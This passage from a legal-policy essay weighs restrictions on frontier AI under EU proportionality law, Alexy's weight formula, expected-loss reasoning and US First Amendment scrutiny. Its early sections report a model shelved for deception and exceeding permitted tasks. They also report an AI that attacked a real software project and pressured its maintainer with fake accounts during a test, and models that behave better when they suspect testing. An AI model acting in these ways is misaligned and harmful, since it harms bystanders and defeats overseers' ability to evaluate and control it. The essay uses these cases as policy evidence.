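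If a model is much better at hacking than any public one, removing training data would not protect as well as withholding the weights. Withholding the weights is still a fairly narrow measure if the developer continues to sell access to the model through its own servers.

### Tests that lead to action

A safety test protects people only if a bad result changes what the developer does. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters added that the model had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble staying within its permitted tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

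Here a targeted measure achieved what a deployment cap would have achieved for that model, and customers waited only a month or two longer for a replacement. The case is a counterexample to the claim that a company will always release a model once it has paid for it. It is weak evidence of how often tests work, because the public learns of models that fail but not of dangerous ones that pass. OpenAI also chose the standard and could have relaxed it. And shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally, where a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions might do the most damage.

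An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raises doubts about the tests themselves. During a hacking exercise in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute said no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, describes replays of the scenario. In some runs, researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A test that relied on asking a model what it considered harmful would have missed the danger. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often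 that they were being tested.

That second finding makes the improvement hard to interpret. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 2 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, the measured attack rate is 18.2 percent. If it suspects a test in 60 percent of runs, the measured rate falls to 9.2 percent, though the model would be just as dangerous in real use. The newer models may well be safer, but to find out, testers would need scenarios that models cannot tell from ordinary work, or records of what models do in actual use.

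The study also cannot show how well the safeguards would have worked, because they were off. The most useful experiment for the necessity step would run the same scenario with and without safeguards and compare the rates. Such tests also need containment, since this one reached a stranger's project before anyone intended it to.

### The pace of progress

Testing and repair take time, so a duty that works today may work less well if models improve faster. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before its launch. If models improved twice as fast, the same team would have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability.

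In November, METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The estimate covers only one company, and progress on less clearly specified tasks may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

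If AI progress doubled in speed, each quarterly summary that California requires on the risks of internal use would cover as much progress as six months bring now, and Illinois's annual audit would cover as much as two years do. Legislators could respond by tying these duties to events. For example, a developer might have to reassess its risks whenever a model passed a capability test or took over a new part of the developer's research, even if the developer had just filed a report.

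Faster progress also weakens caps. If progress in algorithms had also doubled in speed, a fixed limit on training computation would weaken as much in two years as it would in four at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The speed-up is therefore a reason against any rule that legislators rarely update. It favors a cap only if the cap stops the research causing the speed-up, as a limit on using new models for AI research might.

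METR's work is also relevant to who should do the checking. As an outside evaluator with access to internal data, METR concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A duty to publish a risk report would not have revealed this.

### Which risks narrower measures can handle

The evidence for narrower measures is strongest for misuse of hosted models by ordinary criminals, especially when they use a known technique. The developer can block the technique, watch for repeated attempts and cut off an account, and most of the damage from a missed attack can be repaired. Anthropic's own results, with some support from government testers, suggest that a fix protects roughly as well as a shutdown when other available models can already do the same harm. If someone fully bypassed the safeguards of a model with unmatched abilities, a short suspension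 could be necessary because no filter would be ready.

Filters are much less effective against the risk of publishing such a model's weights. Moonshot's figures show a real but small reduction, and nobody can add protection after release. For biological weapons, Fable's filters clearly burden researchers, but there is no comparable measurement of how much they hinder a capable attacker. A government could reasonably keep broader restrictions in this area while it gathers that evidence, since an error could kill many people before anyone corrected it.

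The evidence is thinnest for loss of control inside a laboratory. OpenAI's decision concerned release, the British study ran without cyber safeguards, and METR measured speed rather than safety. None of them compares closely monitoring an internal model with using a cap to prevent it from being built. The case for caps also lacks evidence, because no country has yet enforced one and measured how many secret projects it missed.

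## How much evidence of danger a restriction needs

Nobody has measured how well a cap on frontier AI would prevent disasters, or how likely those disasters are. Governments still have to decide whether to impose one now or wait for better evidence. The result of a proportionality test therefore depends on how the law treats uncertain harm. If only proven harms count, almost no restriction on future models can pass, but if every imaginable harm counts, almost any can.

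### The precautionary principle in EU law

EU law falls between these extremes. The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a serious risk before scientists are certain of it. The EU treaty in force in 2000 mentioned the principle only for the environment, but the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends it to human, animal and plant health. That wording could cover an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, but probably not AI-assisted fraud.

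The Commission calls the decision to act political and separates it from the choice of a measure, which must satisfy the usual legal principles, including proportionality. Before either decision, officials should obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and includes the degree of uncertainty in each part.

The evaluation has four parts. For a model that is good at hacking, scientists would identify the hazard (the model writes working attack code), describe how the damage grows with the model's skill, estimate how many attackers would have access to the model and how many systems are vulnerable, and use these findings to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Testers can identify the hazard fairly well, but describing how damage grows with skill is much harder because AI has no equivalent of the curves that relate a chemical's dose to its effects.

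Gaps in the evidence do not excuse inaction. According to the European Commission, officials may act without proof of cause and effect or a numerical probability, and they should consider the views of a credible minority of scientists. But the Commission also warns that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates a risk. If five assumptions each double the estimate, the result is 32 times too high.

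The EU's Court of First Instance considered how little evidence can justify a restriction in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Council had withdrawn its authorization of an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, fearing that resistance to antibiotics would pass from animals to people. The court upheld the ban even though nobody had proved that link when the Council acted, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer lost on every claim, according to a case summary by the United Nations' environment program (UNEP).

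The judgment also set a minimum standard of evidence. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes it as holding that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence", but a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture". The assessment must address how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

### Which AI dangers are more than conjecture

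Misuse for hacking clearly meets the *Pfizer* standard, since testers have measured models' hacking ability and models have broken into real systems. Loss of control is harder to classify. The British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project shows that a model can do harm its operators did not intend, but human extinction would require several further steps that nobody has observed.

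Supporters of caps could answer by dividing the danger into steps and testing each one. Researchers can check whether a model deceives its overseers, evades monitoring, copies itself to other machines or acquires money. Positive results would make the sequence less conjectural. But no one can safely test the last step, in which a system overpowers humanity, so a court that required proof of it could not act in time. Under *Pfizer*, a judge could reasonably accept that the danger is real enough to justify some precaution and still doubt that the evidence supports the most severe precaution.

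The communication accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, though in other cases it would be disproportionate. Officials should not aim for zero risk, and they should first look for less restrictive measures that protect equally well, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure or provisional limits. They should also treat similar dangers consistently, so a government that tolerates a given chance of catastrophe from laboratories studying dangerous viruses would have to explain why it tolerates only a much lower chance from AI.

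### Restrictions that last until the evidence improves

Precautionary measures are provisional, but they need not have an end date. The European Commission would keep them as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. World Trade Organization rules on food safety, animal health and plant health have a similar exception for measures adopted on insufficient evidence. A government that uses this exception must rely on the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission adds that tight budgets and other political priorities should not excuse long delays.

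The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill fits this model poorly, because its end would not depend on what scientists had learned. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose fits better, because ending it would require progress on safety. Even so, a cap on training might prevent some of the research needed to lift it. If control problems appear only in larger models, experiments on smaller ones will not show whether anyone has solved them. A government that relied on the precautionary principle should therefore fund safety research during the cap, and might have to allow a few larger experiments under close supervision.

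### Dangers that restrictions create

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions create risks too. Patients may die from a drug's side effects if a regulator approves it too early, or from the disease if approval comes too late. A rule against every action that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. A cap on AI could similarly delay medical research, deprive defenders of tools for finding software flaws, or let a less careful country take the lead. Someone who calls the cap "precautionary" may be ignoring these dangers.

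The EU's version of the principle largely avoids this objection because it requires officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, in both the short and the long term. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cap reduces the chance of a catastrophe at home from 2 to 1 percent but raises the chance of one abroad from 1 to 1.5 percent. If the two cannot both happen, the total chance of a catastrophe falls from 3 to 2.5 percent. If the chance abroad instead rises to 2.5 percent, the total rises to 3.5 percent, and caution is not a reason to adopt the cap.

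Another reply is that people can recover from most delays but not from extinction, and Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophic risks. Yet some harms from delay are also permanent. A late cure cannot help patients who have already died, and a dictatorship that gained a decisive lead in AI might keep it. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument against concerns about ordinary commercial losses, but a much weaker one against the claim that a cap would itself cause a permanent disaster.

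### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), proposed a formula that shows where uncertainty enters the balancing step. It compares the freedom that a measure restricts with the interest that the measure protects:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the restricted freedom and the bottom line the protected interest. I₁ is how intensely the measure interferes with the freedom, and I₂ is how badly the protected interest would suffer without the measure. A is the abstract weight of each interest, meaning its importance apart from the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. The measure fails if W is above 1, because the freedom then outweighs the protected interest, and passes if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two sides tie and the choice is left to the legislature.

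Alexy scores intensity as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He scores reliability as 1 for certain or reliable assumptions, 1/2 for plausible ones and 1/4 for those that are merely not evidently false. Suppose the two abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out. If a cap imposes a serious and certain burden on developers, the burden scores 4 × 1 = 4. If the cap is meant to prevent a serious harm for which the evidence is weak, preventing that harm scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The cap fails because its burden outweighs its benefit by 4 to 1. A light duty meant to prevent the same harm has a burden of only 1, so the two sides tie.

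| Evidence of serious harm | Cap (burden 4) | Moderate restriction (burden 2) | Light duty (burden 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 4, fails | 2, fails | 1, tie |
| Plausible (1/2) | 2, fails | 1, tie | 1/2, passes |
| Reliable (1) | 1, tie | 1/2, passes | 1/4, passes |

Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its factual basis must be. Better evidence can therefore save an unchanged measure that would otherwise fail. Here, even with reliable evidence, the reasons for the cap at most equal the reasons against it, but that is enough if the court defers to the legislature's choice.

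The burden of a cap is certain insofar as developers lose the freedom to train, but it is uncertain whether the unbuilt models would have produced cures or economic growth. If those lost benefits are what makes the burden serious, the evidence for them may be as weak as the evidence of catastrophe. If the evidence on both sides is rated 1/4, the case for the cap and the case against it tie.

Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. Even a serious threat to public health, scored as 4, would then count for only 4 × 1/2 = 2. Because the ban survived, Alexy infers that the interference with liberty can have been moderate at most. This reasoning shows how easily someone could choose the scores after deciding the case. The formula would not prevent a court that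 wanted to uphold an AI cap on plausible evidence from calling the burden moderate. Alexy treats the numbers as an illustration of judgments that lawyers must defend with reasons.

### Why extinction does not fit the scale

The highest harm score on the three-step scale is 4, for "serious" harm. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a month and the death of everyone on Earth would both score 4. Weak evidence reduces both scores to 1, and the same cap fails under the formula in both cases.

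Alexy accepts that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than a general freedom to act. If life has a weight of 4 and the freedom to train models a weight of 1, the cap in the example ties instead of failing. But the higher weight favors every measure that protects life, so it still does not distinguish preventing one death from preventing eight billion.

Alexy also describes a scale with nine grades, whose values double from 1 to 256. If extinction scored 256, weak evidence would reduce that to 64. A cap would tie if its burden fell in the lowest of the three serious grades, which is also worth 64, and would fail if its burden fell in the next grade up. This longer scale also has a maximum. Alexy's example of its top grade is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, so imprisoning one person would have the same score as the extinction of humanity. He rejects much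 finer scales because people could not understand or justify the grades.

The formula understates the size of the worst harms, but its reliability scale can overstate the evidence for them. The scale's lowest value is 1/4, so even a fanciful fear gets that much weight unless it is evidently false. An extinction scenario with almost no evidence would count a quarter as much as one with excellent evidence.

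### What an expected-loss calculation adds

An expected-loss calculation multiplies each harm by its probability, with no upper limit on the harm. In an invented example, a testing duty costs $5 billion and would prevent 60 percent of the risk of extinction from AI, while a cap costs $500 billion and would prevent 90 percent. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million and future generations are ignored, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Under this calculation, the cap is the better choice only if its extra protection is worth more than the extra $495 billion it costs.

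| Chance of extinction without either measure | Expected loss | Value of the cap's extra protection | Worth $495 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 trillion | $240 trillion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $8 trillion | $2.4 trillion | Yes |
| 0.001% | $80 billion | $24 billion | No |

The cap becomes worthwhile once the probability of the disaster reaches about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. It would not be worthwhile against a cyberattack that would cause $200 billion of damage, because even if the attack were certain, the cap's extra protection would be worth only $60 billion. Alexy's short scale gives the two disasters the same score, although one is 40,000 times as costly as the other.

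The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cap prevents much more of the risk than the duty does, so two people who agree on the danger could still disagree about the cap. If the difference were one percentage point instead of thirty, the cap would be worthwhile only if the probability of extinction were above about 0.6 percent. If the cap drove development into secret or careless laboratories and prevented less of the risk than the duty, a higher probability of extinction would strengthen the case against it.

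A well-known weakness of expected-loss reasoning is that, when the possible loss is this large, a tiny invented probability can outweigh any ordinary burden a restriction imposes. Someone could justify banning almost any new technology by imagining a one-in-a-million route to extinction. The *Pfizer* rule against conjecture helps here because it requires some scientific support for a harm before anyone calculates the expected loss. When a harm has that support, an expected-loss calculation shows its scale better than Alexy's formula does. Giving a range of probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure, especially if the range includes the chance that the restriction itself makes things worse.

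### Balancing inside the AI Act

Legal scholars have proposed using Alexy's formula to check the AI Act's risk categories. They first assess a realistic scenario using four factors from climate research: the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and existing protections. They then weigh how much a category's restrictions would interfere with the system's purpose against the importance of the values at risk. A ban scores 16 for interference, a high-risk classification 4, limited-risk duties 2 and the minimal-risk category 1.

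Their worked example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They score a ban's interference with public safety, which the software is meant to serve, at 16 and give public safety a weight of 4. They give the principle that courts punish people only for their own guilt a weight of 4 and an importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, and they conclude that the ban is justified.

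Under Alexy's rule, a ban that scores 4 fails, but the scholars accept any result from 1 to 4. A result above 4 would mean that the restrictions were too harsh, and one below 1 that they were too lenient. The scholars accept this range because they also rely on ALARP, a principle from safety engineering that requires a company to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, the cost of a precaution may exceed its benefit as long as the cost is not grossly disproportionate.

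For simplicity, the proposal also leaves out the reliability of the evidence. Omitting it would reverse the earlier results for frontier AI. Without the factor of 1/4, the cap scores 4/4 = 1 and falls within the accepted range, while the light duty scores 1/4 and counts as too lenient. The proposal's scenarios do consider how likely a harm is, but a probability based on years of court records deserves more trust than one based on a few experts' guesses, so the formula needs a separate term for reliability.

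Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) also uses ALARP to explain the act. Teichmann sees the act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, as precautionary. But providers may sell high-risk systems once they have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which depends on the state of the art. If engineers find a better defense against manipulated inputs, for instance, a provider that ignores it may no longer comply, even though its product is no more dangerous than before.

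ALARP lets the law grow stricter without new legislation, but it could work badly for frontier AI if regulators asked only whether further risk reduction was practicable. A developer might argue, perhaps correctly, that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is as low as practicable because nobody knows how to reduce the chance of losing control any further. ALARP therefore needs an upper limit on risk that applies even when no better safeguard exists. Teichmann recognizes such a limit for high-risk systems, which companies should not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but notes that the act gives no numerical threshold for harms to fundamental rights. The AI Futures Project offers an illustrative ceiling of 1 percent a month, which gives people a specific number to debate.

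### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. The EU has no single rule on which side that is. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. A precautionary measure can shift the burden of proof to the producer, but only case by case.

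A burden of proof can mean the duty to produce evidence, for example by running tests and sharing the results, or it can mean the risk of losing if the evidence remains inconclusive. Debates about AI often confuse the two. The Commission's text is mainly about the duty to produce evidence, and there is a strong argument for placing that duty on developers. They have the model, the computers and the records of earlier failures, so they can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.

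The second is much more contentious. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has about a 0.6 percent chance. If the government must prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it cannot stop the flagged model. If the developer must instead show that the chance of danger is below 0.1 percent, it can release neither model.

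Scher and colleagues would place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to resume development, because an error could kill everyone. Ebers would have legislators either regulate everyone who handles a model or wait for clearer evidence. He in effect places the burden on the government when it proposes new prescriptive rules. His position protects developers from rules based on speculative fears, but rewards them for not looking for dangers. Placing the burden on developers gives them a reason to investigate, but may demand proof that nobody can provide.

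Estimates of catastrophic risk do not settle the matter, partly because they measure different things.

| Who | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, citing many experts | 2025 | About 10% for human extinction from future AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go very badly |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | 75% for an irreversible AI takeover in a race at full speed, and around 40% with regulation |
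| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | 2025 | None; they think such probabilities lack a sound basis |

Amodei's figure is higher than the one Scher and colleagues cite, although he opposes the pause they want. "Very badly" may include outcomes short of extinction, and someone who fears AI can still think the downsides of a pause are too great. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure applies only if a particular kind of race occurs.

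Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most basic objection, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI takeover. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past AI takeovers and no accepted theory from which to calculate their frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient and help whether the pessimists or the optimists are right. This uncertainty is a good reason not to put 10 percent into a formula as though it had been measured, but it doesn't justify putting in zero. A legislature that rejects a cap because the probability is unknown has still accepted some level of risk.

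The European Commission quotes a World Trade Organization ruling that differing views among qualified scientists may indicate scientific uncertainty, the situation the precautionary principle is meant for. Expert estimates can therefore help a government show that it is not acting on pure conjecture, even when they conflict. They support a particular measure less strongly, because an expert who thinks disaster is likely may know little about whether a cap would prevent it.

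A sensible rule would require stronger evidence for more severe restrictions, as Alexy's second law suggests. Credible evidence that a danger is possible would be enough to make developers test for it and report the results. To hold back a particular model, officials would need a bad test result or a developer's refusal to test, and would also have to meet any threshold of harm the legislature had set. A long cap on all frontier models would need evidence that these narrower measures leave too much risk. If the government fears extinction, it need not show that disaster is more likely than not, but it should give reasons to think that the cap would reduce the total danger. It should have to meet the same standard if a legislature requires developers to prove that their models could never escape human control, because no accepted test can prove that today and the requirement would amount to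 a ban.

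## How strictly courts would review the choice

A legislature can choose to demand stronger evidence for heavier restrictions. Whether judges would require it to do so depends on the court and the right the developer invokes. EU judges ask whether a milder measure would have worked, but they usually accept the legislature's answer. American judges may ignore milder measures or insist on the mildest one that works, depending mostly on whether they think the law restricts speech.

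### The European Union

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids any Union action from going further than the treaties' objectives require. When a measure limits a fundamental right, Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the limit to have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary for a genuine public aim or to protect other people's rights.

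An AI developer would most naturally invoke the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. This right is fairly weak because the Charter recognises it only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches had to let competitors show short extracts without paying towards the cost of those rights. The European Court of Justice held that governments may interfere with business freedom in many ways for the public good. It considered a milder rule, under which competitors would have paid part of the cost, but found that the price might stop some of them from using the extracts.

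In *Fedesa*, the hormone case, the court said that a legislature with several suitable measures available must choose the least onerous. But because farm policy involves political choices, the court would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The court has since been equally lenient in other fields that require complex political, economic or technical assessments, and frontier AI would surely be one of them. So if the EU capped training at 10^25 FLOP, a developer could not win merely by showing that mandatory testing would protect almost as well at a much lower cost.

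The court is less lenient when a law interferes seriously with a more sensitive right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled a directive that made telephone and internet companies store data on nearly everyone's communications for at least six months. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but the directive covered people with no link to any crime. The court held that such a serious interference with privacy reduced the legislature's discretion. A compute limit would mainly affect business freedom. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict scientific research, which Article 13 of the Charter protects, and their proposed interviews with researchers might intrude on privacy. An EU court could therefore accept the compute limit quickly and examine the research ban closely.

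The legislature must also show that it considered the relevant facts. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the court annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the Council had left out some labour costs when estimating whether growers could still make a profit. A developer challenging an AI cap could look for a similar gap, such as an impact assessment that never compared the cap with vetted access.

Decisions about a single company can get closer review than general laws. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission imposes on a company. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, judges would probably defer to its technical judgment but check that the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete. A law that stopped every company from training large models could get lighter review than an order that stopped a single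 company. The court has also tended to be stricter with national laws that obstruct trade, such as Germany's beer purity law, than with the EU's own legislation.

### Three levels of scrutiny in the United States

American courts review most economic regulation under the rational basis test. A law survives if judges can think of any reasonable connection between it and a legitimate aim, even if the legislature had no evidence of that connection and a milder law would have worked.

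Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech without targeting its content. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required performers at a bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician. An appeals court struck down the rule because the city could have controlled the noise in less intrusive ways. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that such a rule need not be the least restrictive means. It is enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule, and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

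Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that target speech because of its content. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court kept on hold a federal law that threatened website operators with prison if they let minors see online pornography. Parents could install filters instead, and the government had not shown that filters would work less well than the law.

| Standard | What must be shown | Role of milder measures |
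|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The challenger must rule out every reasonable justification | None |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The government must show an important aim and a reasonably close fit | Evidence that the law is too broad |
| Strict scrutiny | The government must show a compelling aim and narrow tailoring | The law fails if one would work as well |

In the earlier invented example, a deployment cap removed five more units of harm than vetted access but cost four times as much. The cap would pass the rational basis test without any of these figures. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could point to the five extra units, but a judge might still find the cap substantially too broad. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that the five-unit difference was real.

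Judges can apply the same standard more or less strictly. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny to strike down buffer zones around abortion clinics because Massachusetts had not seriously tried less intrusive measures. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it used the same standard to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. The company proposed milder measures, including disclosure, but the Court gave Congress latitude to choose how to address a national security threat. If Congress justified a broad AI restriction on similar grounds, the government would rely heavily on *TikTok*.

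### Whether models and outputs are speech

Developers would get the most protection if courts followed *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024). Paradis distinguishes an AI system's algorithms from its weights. He regards algorithms as instructions, which governments can generally regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and a language model's weights as data that represent a large body of human writing. Developers decide which texts to include and how much each should count, much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

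Critics object that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, yet the music stored there is still speech. He concludes that strict scrutiny should apply to laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models, which would include a cap on training computation.

That conclusion seems too strong even if weights are speech. Music is speech too, and in *Ward* the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a rule controlling its volume. A limit of 10^26 FLOP applies equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. Paradis would have a much stronger case against a law that told developers which texts to use.

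Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, nearly reverse his ranking. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code and discuss them with each other, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a government license. A federal appeals court treated source code, which programmers can read, as expression, but did not extend that protection to object code, the version a computer runs. The decision does not bind other courts, and Mark and Scher consider the question unsettled.

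By this reasoning, the training limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence, which Scher also co-wrote, would be much easier to defend in an American court than its research ban.

A separate dispute is whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, relies first on the public's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the American reader's right to receive the material, regardless of the foreign publisher's rights. Barthold argues that readers have the same right to a chatbot's answers. He adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails, just as a newspaper does when it chooses articles.

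The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer cannot predict what it will write and might disagree with much of it, so the outputs are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are a parent's. They aren't the user's speech either, because the user asks for an answer they don't already have. Salib still accepts that people have an interest in reading the outputs and using them to express themselves. Courts would protect those interests with weaker tests, either intermediate scrutiny or a requirement that the government have a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason.

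Salib's argument is convincing when an agent writes attack code on its own, but less so when someone spends an hour working with a model on a political essay. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that outputs count as the speech of the people who use the model as a tool but not as the model's own. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech. The case later settled.

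The choice of theory would matter most for broad filters. A ban on instructions for making a pandemic virus would probably survive under any of these views, and an order to stop models from criticizing the president would probably fail. If Congress required models to refuse all questions about virology, Salib's tests might allow this as a reasonable precaution, but Barthold would insist on strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that a filter allowing harmless research would be less effective.

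### Licenses and prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops expression before it occurs. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They know of one rare success for the government, in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published similar information.

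Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the same standard. They doubt that a speculative danger would meet it, even if the danger were human extinction. By contrast, the government had already seen what a hydrogen bomb could do. Since they wrote, AI agents have broken into real systems, so better evidence would now support a ban on publishing a particular hacking method. The evidence for a general ban on research into more efficient training remains much weaker.

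A licensing scheme is easier to defend, because it lets a developer publish once it meets a standard. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a system needs safeguards, and Mark and Scher combine these with a rule from other cases into four requirements:

- The agency must have clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
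- It must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The last requirement conflicts with the view that developers, like drug companies, should have to prove their products safe. A film distributor does not have to prove that a film is harmless, and if a court treated publishing a model's weights as speech, Congress might have to design its AI license the same way. Congress could still require developers to run tests and hand over the results, as long as the agency had to justify refusing a license.

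The full *Freedman* safeguards may not apply if the license doesn't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in public parks without requiring the city to go to court and defend each refusal. The system still had to give officials adequate standards for their decisions and let applicants challenge those decisions in court. A license that depended on secure storage of a model's weights would resemble the park permit, while one that depended on what the model writes about viruses would be closer to the film censorship in *Freedman*.

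Mark and Scher argue that safety tests target dangerous conduct rather than opinions, but admit that judges could disagree, since most tests examine text. Legally required training could also have side effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. A developer could argue that an order to change a model's answers about weapons might also change its answers about politics.

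A licensing requirement could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to groups the government had designated as terrorist organizations. A requirement that covered only models that give substantial help with biological weapons would have a good chance of being upheld. One that covered every model above a compute threshold would be less likely to trigger strict scrutiny but harder to defend under it.

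### Four measures compared

| Measure | If models are not speech | If models are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Rational basis | Probably intermediate scrutiny; strict scrutiny on Paradis's view |
| Release license | Rational basis | Safeguards against prior restraint; strict scrutiny if approval depends on content |
| Disclosure duty | First Amendment review, because the company itself must speak | The same |
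| Tax on AI companies | Rational basis | Rational basis for a general tax; stricter review for one that singles out a few developers |

The disclosure duty is usually the mildest of the four measures, yet it is the only one certain to face a serious First Amendment challenge. Whatever the legal status of its model, a company can argue that the state is forcing it to publish statements against its will. A court that agreed with Salib could uphold a complete halt to training under the rational basis test, but strike down a safety report requirement because of the questions it made the company answer. This could happen because American courts first ask which kind of freedom a measure restricts, whereas a proportionality test would compare how much each measure restricts the developer.

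Courts usually uphold taxes, but they may strike down one that falls on only a few speakers. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The state exempted the first $100,000 a publisher spent on them each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Court feared that a government could use such a tax to punish particular publishers. If models were speech, a tax on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have a similar weakness, because it would fall on a few companies. A general tax on data centers or corporate profits would avoid the problem but do less for safety.

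An agency has to justify more than Congress does. Judges can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if it ignored an important part of the problem, including an obvious alternative. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require clear authority from Congress for any major new licensing scheme. If an agency capped training under an old statute, a developer could therefore win a challenge without making a free speech argument.

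### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

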